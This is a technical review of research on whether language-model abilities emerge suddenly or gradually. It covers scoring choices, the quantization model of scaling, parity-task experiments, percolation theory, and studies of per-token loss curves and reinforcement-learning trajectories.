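Most reviews now hold that scoring does not explain every jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others, including cases where runs with different seeds split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails. In such cases, according to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), a researcher who trains one model at each size may see a jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

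*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) shifts attention from whether a score is continuous to what baseline it should be compared with. On a four-option exam, for example, assigning equal probability to every option gives a Brier score of 0.75. A fall from 1.2 to 0.75 can therefore happen just because a model becomes less confident in its wrong answers, while an equal fall from 0.75 to 0.30 requires it to put more probability on the correct ones.

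Other researchers have looked for several continuous measures that change together. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks during training in measures that include word length and the range of vocabulary, and interprets them as a real reorganisation of the model. When several measures break together, it is unlikely that the definition of any one of them created the break. But word length and vocabulary are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be. These measures also describe the model's text, so a break in them doesn't show what changed in the computation that produced it.

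The choice of threshold affects even the order in which capabilities seem to appear. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares this order in every pair of nine models. With a fixed pass mark of 0.5, the average rank correlation is 0.86, so the models seem to learn tasks in much the same order. When a task instead counts as learned once a model reaches half of its own best score, the average falls to 0.53, and one pair of models has a correlation of only 0.09. This relative rule can count a task as learned when the model still does it badly, if the model never gets much better at it.

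*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, reports that sharp changes also appear within single training runs, in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations. These changes are harder to explain by scoring than a jump between finished models, because they involve no gap between model sizes. The review treats as an open question which changes in behaviour reflect changes in the underlying mechanism.

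### From scores back to learning

Re-scoring leaves the model's answers unchanged, so any difference between two curves must come from the scoring. If a jump in exact match disappears when researchers plot the log-probability of the same answers, the jump is no longer evidence that the model learned suddenly. But the smoother curve may still be an average over questions that each changed in a step, so researchers need separate scores for each question, at closely spaced checkpoints, to test whether the model learned gradually.

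Researchers also have to choose a scale, and even two continuous scales can make the same progress look gradual or sudden. Suppose the probability of a right answer to a question grows by the same percentage at every checkpoint, from one in a million to one half. Its logarithm rises in a straight line, while the probability itself stays below 0.05 for the first 82% of the run and makes most of its gain in the rest. On the logarithmic scale, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes up 89% of the training completed by that point. On the probability scale, it takes up 17%. The logarithm is better for detecting early progress and the probability is closer to what a user would notice, but neither is the model's "true" rate of learning.

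A scoring rule can't detect a change that doesn't affect a network's outputs. A network might switch from memorised sums to a general method of addition while its probabilities on those sums barely move, so testing it only on those sums could produce a smooth curve under every scoring rule. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* recommends combining continuous scores with probes of the network's internal mechanisms, and comparing the results across model sizes and seeds while controlling for prompts and calibration. Testing on new sums would also help, because a network that has only memorised its training sums should fail on new ones.

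## How many separate skills can add up to a smooth training loss

Training loss averages over the tokens that one model predicts and the skills those predictions require, whereas a psychologist's group curve averages over learners. The arithmetic is the same, but the closest counterpart to training loss in psychology is one person learning many things, like the learner in Novikov's model who masters 100 situations one by one.

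But skills in a network share the same weights, so learning one can speed up, delay or undo another, whereas people in a group don't affect each other's learning. Each skill also affects the loss in proportion to how often the text requires it, while each person counts equally in the average. Evidence that networks learn in steps has to come from networks, because the experiments on people and animals had mixed results, and when people do improve suddenly, the usual explanation is that they found a rule or noticed a repetition. That has no obvious counterpart in a program that adjusts its weights slightly after each batch of text.

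### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed the best-known theory of how steps could produce a smooth loss. It makes three assumptions:

- Predicting text takes a large number of separate skills, such as recalling a particular fact or continuing a numbered list. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which skills it has. (The theory calls these skills quanta, after the indivisible packets of energy in physics.)
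- Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first. A larger or longer-trained network therefore has all the skills of a smaller one, plus some rarer ones.
- The frequencies of the skills follow a power law. If skill 1 is the most common, skill 2 the next, and so on, predictions need skill k with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is a positive constant.

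The derivation adds two simplifications. Each prediction depends on only one skill, and every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it. The reducible loss (the part above the floor) is then proportional to the share of predictions whose skill the network still lacks. After K skills, that share is proportional to:

Σ (k > K) k^−(1+a) ≈ ∫ (from K to ∞) k^−(1+a) dk = K^−a / a

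The remaining loss therefore falls as a power law, K^−a. If every skill uses the same number of weights, K is proportional to model size N, and the loss falls as N^−a. The exponent for data is different because rarer skills need more text. If a network must see a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it, K grows as D^(1/(1+a)), where D is the amount of data, and the loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). The exponent for training steps is the same as for data if the time a skill takes to learn is inversely proportional to its frequency.

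The theory predicts a smaller exponent for data than for size, which can be tested against published scaling laws. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) gives two sets of estimates for Chinchilla, a family of language models. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the models, found exponents of 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. The theory predicts 0.25 for data from their size exponent, which is close. But Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the results and got 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data, each with an uncertainty of about 0.02. The theory then predicts 0.26 for data, well below their estimate. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model also usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper's own Domino model, in which finishing one skill sets off the next, predicts equal exponents for size and training steps. The mismatch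 counts against the simple rule that frequency alone sets the pace of learning, but not necessarily against the idea that skills are learned in sudden steps, since the Domino model also assumes separate skills.

### How far one skill moves the loss

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) calculates the size of each step. Just before a network learns skill k, the remaining reducible loss is proportional to k^−a / a. Learning the skill reduces the loss by an amount proportional to k^−(1+a), with the same constant, so it eliminates a fraction a/k of the remaining loss.

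The table compares an exponent of 0.5 with 0.083, the exponent for model size that Michaud and colleagues measured in the Pythia language models:

| Skill learned | Cut in remaining loss, a = 0.5 | Cut in remaining loss, a = 0.083 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10th | 5% | 0.8% |
| 100th | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| 1,000th | 0.05% | 0.008% |

With a = 0.5, about one prediction in 83,000 needs the thousandth skill. Learning that skill could take the loss on those predictions from its highest level to its lowest while lowering the average loss by only 0.05%. The first skill accounts for 38% of the reducible loss, so the curve should have visible steps at the start. It becomes smooth only after the network has learned the common skills.

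The steps also get closer together relative to the length of training so far. In the same derivation, the wait between skill k and the next is about (1+a)/k of that length, or 0.15% for the thousandth skill. Dividing the relative fall in loss, a/k, by this relative increase in training time gives a/(1+a), the exponent the quantization model predicts for training steps.

This calculation treats each skill as finished before the next begins. Nam and colleagues also solved a model in which skills take time to develop. The strength of each skill is the product of two numbers, one in each layer of a simple network, and each number grows at a rate proportional to the other. While both are small, they hardly grow. As they increase, they speed each other up, until the skill nears its full strength and growth stops. As a share of its final value, the strength of skill k after t steps is:

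R(t) = 1 / (1 + M·e^(−c·p·t))

Here p is the skill's frequency, c sets the speed of learning, and M is roughly the ratio of the skill's final strength to its initial strength. The result is an S-shaped curve with a delay. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a one-layer model, where every skill starts improving immediately and rare skills improve more slowly.

If each skill begins at a millionth of its final strength, its S-shaped rise from 10% to 90% of that strength takes 27% of the training needed to reach 90%. This share is the same for every skill, but rarer skills take more steps to rise. With a = 0.5, the thousandth skill takes about 32,000 times as many steps as the first, so if the first rises in 100 steps, the thousandth takes about three million.

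The skills also overlap in time. With the same starting strength, only the first two finish before the next one begins. When the thousandth skill reaches 5% of its final strength, about 250 earlier ones are still between 5% and 95%. A late stretch of training would therefore contain hundreds of skills still improving and no isolated steps.

The power law still holds despite this overlap, because the fuller derivation requires only that all skills follow the same curve, steep or gradual, stretched in time according to how rare each skill is. The one-layer model's gradual curves give the same exponent, a/(1+a). As with averages over people, a power law in the training loss is therefore no evidence for steps.

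### Networks trained on parity tasks

Michaud and colleagues tested their theory on multitask sparse parity, a task built to satisfy its assumptions. The network receives a string of 100 random bits and a marker that identifies one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own three positions in the string, and the answer depends on whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. The subtask frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4.

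In small networks with one hidden layer, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the overall loss fell smoothly. When Michaud and colleagues varied the amount of data or the size of the network, they found that each subtask had a rough minimum below which networks failed to learn it. The results for size were noisier, possibly because the random starting weights influenced which subtasks a network learned.

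Parity is unusually favourable to sudden learning. A network that has found two of the three positions predicts no better than one that has found none, because the third bit reverses the answer half the time. This rules out one of the main ways performance could improve gradually, which is through partial discoveries.

Nam and colleagues used the same kind of task to test their solvable model. They set its learning speed to match a network trained on one skill, then predicted when each of five skills would rise in another network. The predictions were close. Similar fits for data and size suggested that the network needed about 800 examples and four hidden neurons per skill, which supports the assumption that each skill requires a fixed amount of both. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the onset times grew as k^(1+a), as predicted. But the two-layer network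 finished learning each skill more slowly than the model, because several neurons contributed to the skill and some developed slowly. The real rises were therefore less abrupt than the model's, at least in their final part.

### Minniti's 64 tasks

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (September 2026) trained a network on 64 parity tasks with two relevant positions each. The most common task made up 21% of the examples and the rarest 0.3%. The loss on each task collapsed at its own time, and by step 13,500 the network had solved all 64. The transition in the average loss was 22.6 times broader than the median task's transition.

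The figure comes from one run, and it depends on how widely the task frequencies varied. If all 64 tasks had been equally common, their transitions would probably have happened closer together and the average would have fallen faster. The factor would probably differ in a language model. The experiment does show that an ordinary network can produce a smooth average from steps far narrower than the average's own transition. These steps arose during training, whereas Smith and Ell programmed them into their simulated learners.

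Another experiment added dependence between skills. Each of 32 tasks combined two parts: one bit that mattered only to that task, and the parity of three bits, which it shared with seven other tasks. The answer was 0 if both parts were 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that knows only one part can be certain of the answer half the time and must guess the rest. A guess between two equally likely answers has a loss of one bit, so the average loss should level off at half a bit. In the task that Minniti and colleagues illustrate, the network had learned the task's own bit by step 750. The loss then stayed near half a bit for more than 10,000 steps, and the network first got every test case right at step 11,400.

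This staircase resembles the result of Trabasso and Bower's concept experiment, in which students who had discovered half the rule performed at an intermediate level. The staircase comes from a single run, though, and a pause at the predicted height doesn't prove that the network computes the two parts separately. If it does, dependence makes the average smoother by splitting one task's fall into smaller steps. But it can also make the average less smooth, because when a network learns a part that eight tasks share, all eight losses can fall together in one large step.

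### What determines the order

The quantization model orders skills by frequency alone. Minniti and colleagues add difficulty, and derive both factors from the way training changes the weights. Each update follows the average of the changes that individual examples call for. Only the examples that need a skill push the weights towards it, so the push is proportional to their share of the data, which they call the skill's demand. The time to learn a skill is then roughly:

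T ∝ κ / p

Here p is the demand and κ is the conditional complexity, which is the distance the weights must move to make the skill reliable, divided by how effectively the relevant examples push them there. It is conditional because it depends on what the network can already do. For example, calculating x⁸ from scratch is hard, but a network that can square a number only has to do so three times.

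Frequency had the most effect on how long a skill took to learn in the experiments. Across the 64 parity tasks, the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, and it ranged from −0.63 to −0.77 in four repeats with new starting weights or a new assignment of frequencies. In a hierarchy of 60 functions, each built on the one above it, learning time was almost exactly inversely proportional to frequency, and each extra level of depth increased learning time by only about 14%.

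Training data can even reverse the learning order that a task's structure suggests. Networks never learned a complex function before the simpler one it was built on when the complex function was 1.1 times as common, but they did in 73 of 96 cases when it was five times as common. In those cases, the networks evidently learned the complex function directly, without using the simpler one, so a model that lacks a component skill may still be close to learning the composite skill.

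Minniti and colleagues also tested the link to scaling laws. They built tasks with exponents of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.34, trained networks of ten widths on each, and measured exponents for network size of 0.20, 0.26 and 0.32. The exponents for data were much less stable. For the 0.34 task, theory predicted a data exponent of 0.25, but the measured value was 0.43 over the first half of the fitted range and 0.12 over the second.

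### Scaling laws without steps

Other theories derive smooth scaling from the structure of the data, without assuming that a network either has a skill or lacks it. One, which Brill traces to Sharma and Kaplan, treats a network as approximating a continuous function over data that lie close to a surface with D dimensions. A larger network can divide this surface into finer pieces. Halving the width of the pieces takes 2^D times as many, so the loss falls slowly with network size N, as N^(−c/D), where c is at least 4 for a common type of network. If c = 4 and D = 40, the loss falls as N^(−0.1).

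*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts that the exponent for data is γ/(2β), where γ describes how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows, and β how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. With more training data, a model can use longer contexts. The predicted exponent matched the experiments, especially when the models could read long contexts. This is a more demanding test than fitting the quantization model's a to a loss curve, because both γ and β come from measurements of the text alone.

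*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) instead starts from the power law in word frequencies. From this it derives how vocabulary grows with the length of a text, then how the information in the text grows, and finally the scaling law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes the quantization model as one of several theories that trace the power law in the loss to power laws in the data, and questions how well such models represent real language modelling.

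These theories explain only the average loss, so they don't rule out sudden steps in individual skills. But they remove an argument for the quantization model, because they explain smooth scaling without hidden skills.

Brill's theory connects the skill-based view with the continuous one using percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly placed links join points into clusters. In Brill's model, two neighbouring data points are linked if the same behaviour is right for both. At or below a critical density of links, the data form many clusters whose sizes follow a power law, much like the skills Michaud and colleagues assumed. Above that density, one cluster dominates, and the continuous theory applies.

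Although the clusters are separate, Brill expects networks to learn them gradually and many at a time. In simulations, the loss on a cluster stayed flat until there was enough data to begin, then fell roughly as the inverse square root of the amount of data. On such a curve, 10% of the improvement is reached at 1.2 times the starting amount of data, and 90% only at 100 times. The share is 99% by the measure of abruptness used for learning curves, which is about as far from a step as possible. Brill simulated a simple nearest-neighbour method, not a neural network, so this is more a consequence of the theory's assumptions than a finding about networks. It does show that data can consist of separate tasks without causing sudden learning.

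### When enough pieces connect

Percolation can also explain why a capability appears late. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on an artificial language with 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. A sentence was valid only if its nouns and properties belonged together. For example, a man can walk, but a telephone can't. The transformer couldn't see every valid pair during training, so it had to infer the rest.

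If the model has seen "man" with "walks" and "tall", and "lawyer" with "tall", it can infer that a lawyer may walk. Each pair it sees links a noun to a property, and chains of links allow further inferences. When there are few links, they form small, separate clusters. Once the number of links passes roughly the square root of (nouns × properties), one large cluster starts to form, and the model can combine words it has never seen together. For one class of 90 nouns and 1,800 properties, the threshold is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs.

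The theory predicts that the onset time is proportional to the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties would double the wait. Lubana and colleagues confirmed this for the model's ability to match nouns with descriptive properties. They had no explanation for why the ability to put scrambled descriptive sentences in order appeared at a time proportional to the number of properties to the power of 1.5, an exponent that rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of nouns.

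A large cluster begins to form abruptly at a percolation threshold, but just above the threshold it grows gradually, in proportion to the number of extra links. The transformer's accuracy on descriptive properties followed a similar pattern. It began to climb at a definite point, then rose slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, to between 30% and 35%. In the same run, its accuracy on which subjects, verbs and objects belong together rose suddenly, from almost zero to nearly perfect at around step 1,000. Several other abilities improved soon afterwards, and the losses on the separate tasks dropped more noticeably than the total loss.

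*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) applies percolation to model size. It suggests that a network can reach a good solution only once it is large enough to represent the intermediate solutions along the way.

### From toy tasks to language models

The parity experiments show that ordinary training can produce late, fairly abrupt gains on separate tasks while the average loss falls smoothly. They are much weaker evidence that language models learn this way, because researchers chose the tasks, set their frequencies and, in most cases, told the network which task each example belonged to. Text has no such labels, and partial knowledge lowers the loss on text, unlike on parity tasks. For example, a model that can predict only that the next word is a noun has a lower loss than one that can't predict even that.

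Most predictions in real text also seem to involve several skills. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on an individual token usually improves at several model sizes, and only some tokens show a single sharp drop. The quantization model can explain a gradual curve by assuming that many skills contribute to it, but almost any curve would then fit the model. To test it, researchers would have to identify the skills independently and use them to predict which tokens should improve together. Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was probably that everything models learn is discrete, and that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

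Minniti and colleagues came closest to language by training a three-layer transformer to write numbers in English, turning "346" into "three hundred forty six". They measured how much each stretch of training helped the network predict each word. Then they tried to explain these gains with a small set of components. Each component either applied to a word or didn't, and could only make the word easier to predict. Most components' gains came in separate bursts, although the method didn't require this. But the components explained only 45% to 53% of the variation in each layer, while the same number of unrestricted components explained 75% to 79%. Part of the gap arose because training sometimes made a word harder to predict, which the restricted components couldn't represent. Even so, skills that are either on or off left about half the variation unexplained in a well-defined task with a known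 procedure.

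## What the loss on single examples shows

Ordinary text isn't labeled with the skills it requires, but anyone who has a model's checkpoints can follow its loss on single tokens. They score every checkpoint on the same texts, which the model didn't train on, and keep a separate curve for each token instead of averaging them. A million tokens scored at 200 checkpoints give a million curves of 200 points each. Here, a token means one occurrence in a particular context, so the word "bank" in two different sentences has two curves.

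### Single tokens under a smooth average

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, tracked the loss on single tokens during the training of OPT, a family of language models from Meta, at six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They had 18 to 36 checkpoints of each model and scored 102,350 tokens from Project Gutenberg books. They fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) and labelled the trend as falling, rising or flat. Only about 60% of the tokens fitted one of these labels.

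Flat tokens were mostly punctuation, prepositions and the later parts of long words, which the models had learned early. On the rising tokens, the model with 1.3 billion parameters got steadily worse after the first 10% of its training, while its average perplexity improved. Larger models got worse on those same tokens and then better again. Xia and colleagues looked for a feature these tokens shared, such as part of speech or position in the text, and found none.

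They also found no abrupt change in anything they examined, but their method was poorly suited to finding one. A sudden drop and a slow decline both produce a downward-sloping line, and the curves they plotted average over all the tokens with the same label. The checkpoints were also far apart. For the models with 13 and 30 billion parameters, the gap was 4,000 steps, which is 16 billion tokens or about 5% of the run.

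Their benchmark results are more informative about abruptness. They picked six BIG-Bench tasks on which performance goes from poor to good once fully trained models reach a certain size, then tracked the scores during training. The scores fluctuated a lot but grew gradually. On these tasks, the jumps between fully trained models didn't correspond to jumps during training, although each score is an average over a task's questions and could hide sudden gains on single questions.

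Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, looked more closely at a much smaller model. They trained a model with 124 million parameters five times, for a million steps each, changing the seed and the order of the training text each time. They saved 222 checkpoints per run, 100 steps apart at the start and 25,000 apart at the end. From about step 10,000, each gap was around 3% of the steps completed so far. They then scored a million tokens from text outside the training set.

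The average loss followed almost the same smooth curve in all five runs, but the loss on many single tokens fell and rose suddenly. The clearest cases are 269 tokens that the models predicted very well in the end but had "forgotten" badly along the way. On 92% of these, the loss at some point rose suddenly by more than 2.5 bits and later recovered. Such a rise means the probability of the right token fell more than fivefold.

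Such a rise can occur even as the model's predictions improve overall. Around step 1,000, the models' predictions mostly reflected how common each token is. Later they most closely matched the statistics of pairs of tokens, then of sequences of three, four and five. Once a model starts to use context, it assigns a lower probability to a token that is common in general but unusual in that context, so the loss on that token rises.

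In the examples that Chang and colleagues plotted, the loss curves have peaks and dips in similar places in all five runs. If the sudden changes were accidents of particular batches of text, they would happen at different points in each run. A token's curve in one run was also typically closer to its curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were, but that figure overstates the agreement about sudden changes, since two curves can be close just because both end at the same loss. Each of the within-run measures, including the amount of forgetting, correlated at 0.65 or more between runs.

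They conclude that a sudden gain must depend on the state the model has reached, because the order of the text differed between runs and its mix stayed the same throughout. This conclusion is sound, but timing alone doesn't support their further suggestion that models can learn some abilities only after others. In the solvable two-layer model of Nam and colleagues, each skill rises late and fast because of its own slow start, independently of other skills.

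The study also doesn't show how sudden these changes were, because none of its measures records how long a change took. Chang and colleagues fitted each token's curve with 25 straight segments on a logarithmic axis. Each segment covers an increase of about 45% in the number of training steps, so the fits can't show whether a change took fewer steps than that.

### When one token depends on several skills

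To get the tens digit in 457 + 268 = 725, a network has to add 5 and 6, then add the 1 carried from the units. Before it learns anything, it might give each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30. If it then learns to add the two digits but mostly ignores carries, it might give the right digit a probability of 0.3, which lowers the loss to 1.20. When it learns to carry, the loss falls close to zero.

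The loss on this token falls twice. Other tens digits improve at the first fall, and other digits that receive a carry improve at the second. If a token depended on a dozen skills, the falls could blend into a smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues called such tokens polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes.

Kangaslahti and colleagues developed a method to separate these falls, which they published at the ICLR conference in 2026. They call it POLCA, for Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation. It treats training as a path through a space with one dimension for each weight, and it estimates how much of each token's change in loss came from movement in particular directions. The procedure has four steps:

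1. **Choose the directions.** At intervals during training, the researchers find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions they have already chosen. (Technically, this is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.)
2. **Divide up the loss.** Between neighbouring checkpoints, they multiply the slope of a token's loss along a direction by the distance the weights moved in that direction, then add a correction for curvature. If the loss falls by 2 per unit of movement and the weights move 0.03 units, that direction accounts for a fall of 0.06.
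3. **Cluster the curves.** For each direction separately, an algorithm groups tokens whose losses along that direction change in similar ways at similar times. It leaves out tokens that fit no group.
4. **Locate the sharpest acceleration.** At each point on a curve, they compare the change over the next Δ steps with the change over the previous Δ, and mark the point where the difference is greatest. If this point comes, on average, after the aggregate loss has flattened out, they count the cluster as having a hidden breakthrough.

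In symbols, the part of token x's change in loss up to checkpoint t that belongs to direction b is:

L_b(x, t) = Σ (i < t) [ (b · ∇L(x; θ_i)) × (b · (θ_(i+1) − θ_i)) + curvature term ]

Here θ_i is the weights at checkpoint i, and ∇L is the slope of the token's loss in every direction. Before clustering, Kangaslahti and colleagues drop any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole run. For each remaining direction, they also drop the tokens whose loss rose along it, which removes about half of the tokens.

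They tested the method on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They scored 5,000 answer digits every 20 steps and used 50 directions. Clustering the digits by their plain losses separated them fairly well by position, because the network learned the thousands, hundreds, tens and units at different times. But at most 51% of the digits in any of these clusters received a carry, compared with 97% in POLCA's best cluster. If the numbers are random, about 45% of tens digits and 50% of hundreds digits receive a carry, so 51% is close to what a random group would contain.

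| How the loss is divided | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not divided | 51% | 0% |
| By individual weight | 79% | 2% |
| Along random directions | 90% | 3% |
| Along high-curvature directions | 97% | 36% |

POLCA had 50 directions in which to find a good cluster, while the plain loss had only one set of curves. Luck can't explain the difference, though, because each cluster had to contain at least 150 digits, and a random group of that size would almost never contain more than 65% carries. The result for random directions suggests that dividing up the loss matters more for finding carries than choosing the right directions, but the choice of directions matters much more for finding late changes than for finding carries.

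The last column is weaker evidence of sudden learning than the word "breakthrough" suggests. Every curve has a point of greatest acceleration, however gradual the curve is, and the definition doesn't require any minimum sharpness. The column therefore shows how often the marked change came late, without showing that it was abrupt. (For a falling loss, the formula as printed is also greatest where a drop ends, not where it begins.)

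Splitting the loss by direction can itself make the loss along one direction suddenly start to fall faster. A train on a curved track may travel north at first and then east, so its eastward progress speeds up even though its overall speed never changes. Similarly, if the weights change direction during training, the loss along one direction may begin to fall quickly as the fall along another slows, while the token's total loss declines steadily. A hidden breakthrough along one direction therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has suddenly become better at anything.

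For English, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens along 30 directions. They discarded four directions, and 22 of the other 26 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved the opposite way from similar-looking phrases in lists. Clustering by plain loss found only a simpler skill, completing multi-token nouns, and showed sudden changes only very early in training.

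The researchers acknowledge that one direction may mix several concepts and that grammatical labels miss other kinds of skill. The method also needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, which may be impractical for large models, and both their models are tiny by current standards. They still conclude that a model either knows a concept or doesn't, "with little middle ground". Their results don't establish this, because they didn't test whether gradual curves would fit the same data equally well.

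### Gains that cancel losses

An average can also hide changes that go in opposite directions, as with the two kinds of noun phrase or the two halves of Zhao's benchmark.

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how much of the movement on single tokens cancels out. If Δᵢ is the change in loss on token i between two checkpoints, their measure is:

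D = 1 − |Σ Δᵢ| / Σ |Δᵢ|

D is 0 if the losses on all tokens move in the same direction, and 1 if the increases and decreases cancel exactly. Suppose the losses on four tokens change by −0.5, −0.3, +0.4 and +0.2. The average loss falls by only 0.05, but the average size of a change is 0.35, so D is 1 − 0.05/0.35, or about 0.86. In general, the average loss rises or falls by M × (1 − D), where M is the average size of a change.

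Mircea and colleagues trained models with 14 to 472 million parameters. In each one, the average loss fell quickly at first, then its decline slowed abruptly somewhere between steps 4,600 and 6,000. To see why, they compared the loss on each token at one checkpoint with its loss after twice as many steps. During the slowdown, the average size of these changes (M) fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which on its own would have slowed progress by a factor of 1.5. The fraction of the changes that cancelled out across tokens (D) rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which slowed it by a factor of ten. Together, these shifts reduced the change in the average loss from 0.375 to 0.025, while the loss on a single token still changed by 0.5 on average.

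Mircea and colleagues traced the cancellation to the weight updates. As training went on, the updates that would lower the loss on different tokens increasingly opposed each other, so lowering it on some tokens raised it on others. They call this zero-sum learning. The loss also became less sharply curved along the updates, which counts against another explanation they considered, that the updates were too large and overshot the best weights for some tokens. Larger models had less cancellation after the slowdown, perhaps because more weights offer more ways to lower the loss on many tokens at once.

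Some opposition is unavoidable, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. When a model learns that "Thank you very" usually continues with "much", its loss rises on the few texts that continue differently. D also includes fluctuations that soon reverse. Mircea and colleagues found less cancellation over longer stretches of training, so part of what they measured is probably these fluctuations rather than lasting trade-offs. D doesn't measure abruptness either, since the opposing changes could all be slow. But a nearly flat loss doesn't mean that a model has stopped changing.

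### Single problems in reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers often train models further by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at each problem, the program marks them, and the training procedure makes the successful attempts more likely. The learning curve for a single problem shows how the share of successful attempts changes during training.

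*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest jump. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write programs, in an invented language, that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. Before training, the model couldn't solve any of the test problems, even with 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass-or-fail mark didn't improve it, because no attempt ever passed. So they first gave partial credit for each test case a program handled correctly, then switched to pass or fail. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of the model's programs passed, and then the success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

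This curve averages over a family of problems, with 100 in the test set. Its abrupt rise is good evidence that most of the curves for individual problems rose abruptly too, though pass-or-fail scoring, such as exact match, may have hidden earlier progress.

The training method adds another threshold. The model learns from differences between 16 attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing when all 16 fail. The share of these groups with at least one success is 1.6% when the success rate is 0.1%, 15% when it is 1%, and 81% when it is 10%. Each improvement therefore speeds up the next, which can produce a long flat stretch and then a fast rise without a sudden change in the model to trigger it.

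*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a similar pattern appears in tasks that need long chains of steps. At each level of difficulty, success stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly to mastery. Until the model can complete a long chain reliably, most of its rewards come from lucky guesses that reach the right answer despite mistakes, and the model learns nothing useful from them.

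Sun and colleagues call their result grokking, a term for sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has fitted its training examples. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), grokking also occurs in large-scale pre-training, at different times for different capabilities.

There is less evidence on truly single problems. In *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and plotted its accuracy on each of several problems separately. The average reward rose quickly and then slowly, but the model learned to solve some problems and later lost the ability. They propose that problems share intermediate reasoning steps, and that when two problems need different continuations from the same step, training strengthens the dominant continuation and nearly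 eliminates the other.

They could check this explanation by matching the losses of ability to particular conflicts in a toy model that replaces the network with random walks on a graph. For the language model, their evidence is that the curves have similar shapes. These curves look more like the opposing changes that Mircea and colleagues measured than like clean steps.

### Telling real steps from false ones

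A search through millions of noisy curves will find some steps by chance. A million tokens and 222 checkpoints give 221 million changes in loss between consecutive checkpoints. If these changes were pure noise with a normal distribution, about 60 would be drops of five standard deviations or more. Real noise is often harder to distinguish from a real step, because a loss that drifts at random can settle at a new level for a while. Accuracy on single problems can also jump by chance. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each of 500 problems at every checkpoint, and researchers made 16 attempts at each, about ten problems per checkpoint would score below 20% or above 80%.

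The best control is to train the model again with a new seed and a new order of text, and see whether the same tokens change at the same stage. Chang and colleagues did this, so theirs is the strongest evidence here that changes on single tokens are more than noise. Xia and colleagues found similar trends on the same tokens in models of different sizes, but this is only a partial check because all the models trained on the same text. With their 5% significance threshold, they would have labelled about 2,600 tokens as rising even if none had really changed. Kangaslahti and colleagues report no repeated runs, so their clusters might change at different times with another seed.

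An easier control is to run the same search on artificial records made from gradual curves and noise, as Harris did in his rat study. None of the studies of single tokens reports doing this. Kangaslahti and colleagues came closest by trying random directions, along which only 3% of clusters had hidden breakthroughs. But the weights tend to swing back and forth along high-curvature directions, so the curves there may be noisier than those along random ones.

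Sparse checkpoints can make slow changes look sudden. In the 13-billion-parameter OPT model, a decline that took 15 billion tokens could fit between two checkpoints and look like a single drop. Researchers can save more checkpoints around the change or, if it is too late for that, report the gap as an upper limit on how long the change took. This is a minor worry for Chang and colleagues' runs and the addition experiment, where the gaps were small. In the English experiment, checkpoints were 200 steps apart, so a change near step 2,000 could have lasted 200 steps, 10% of the training up to that point, and still fallen between two checkpoints. Close checkpoints are useful only if researchers measure how long each change took and compare how well a step and a gradual curve fit it, which neither study reports doing.

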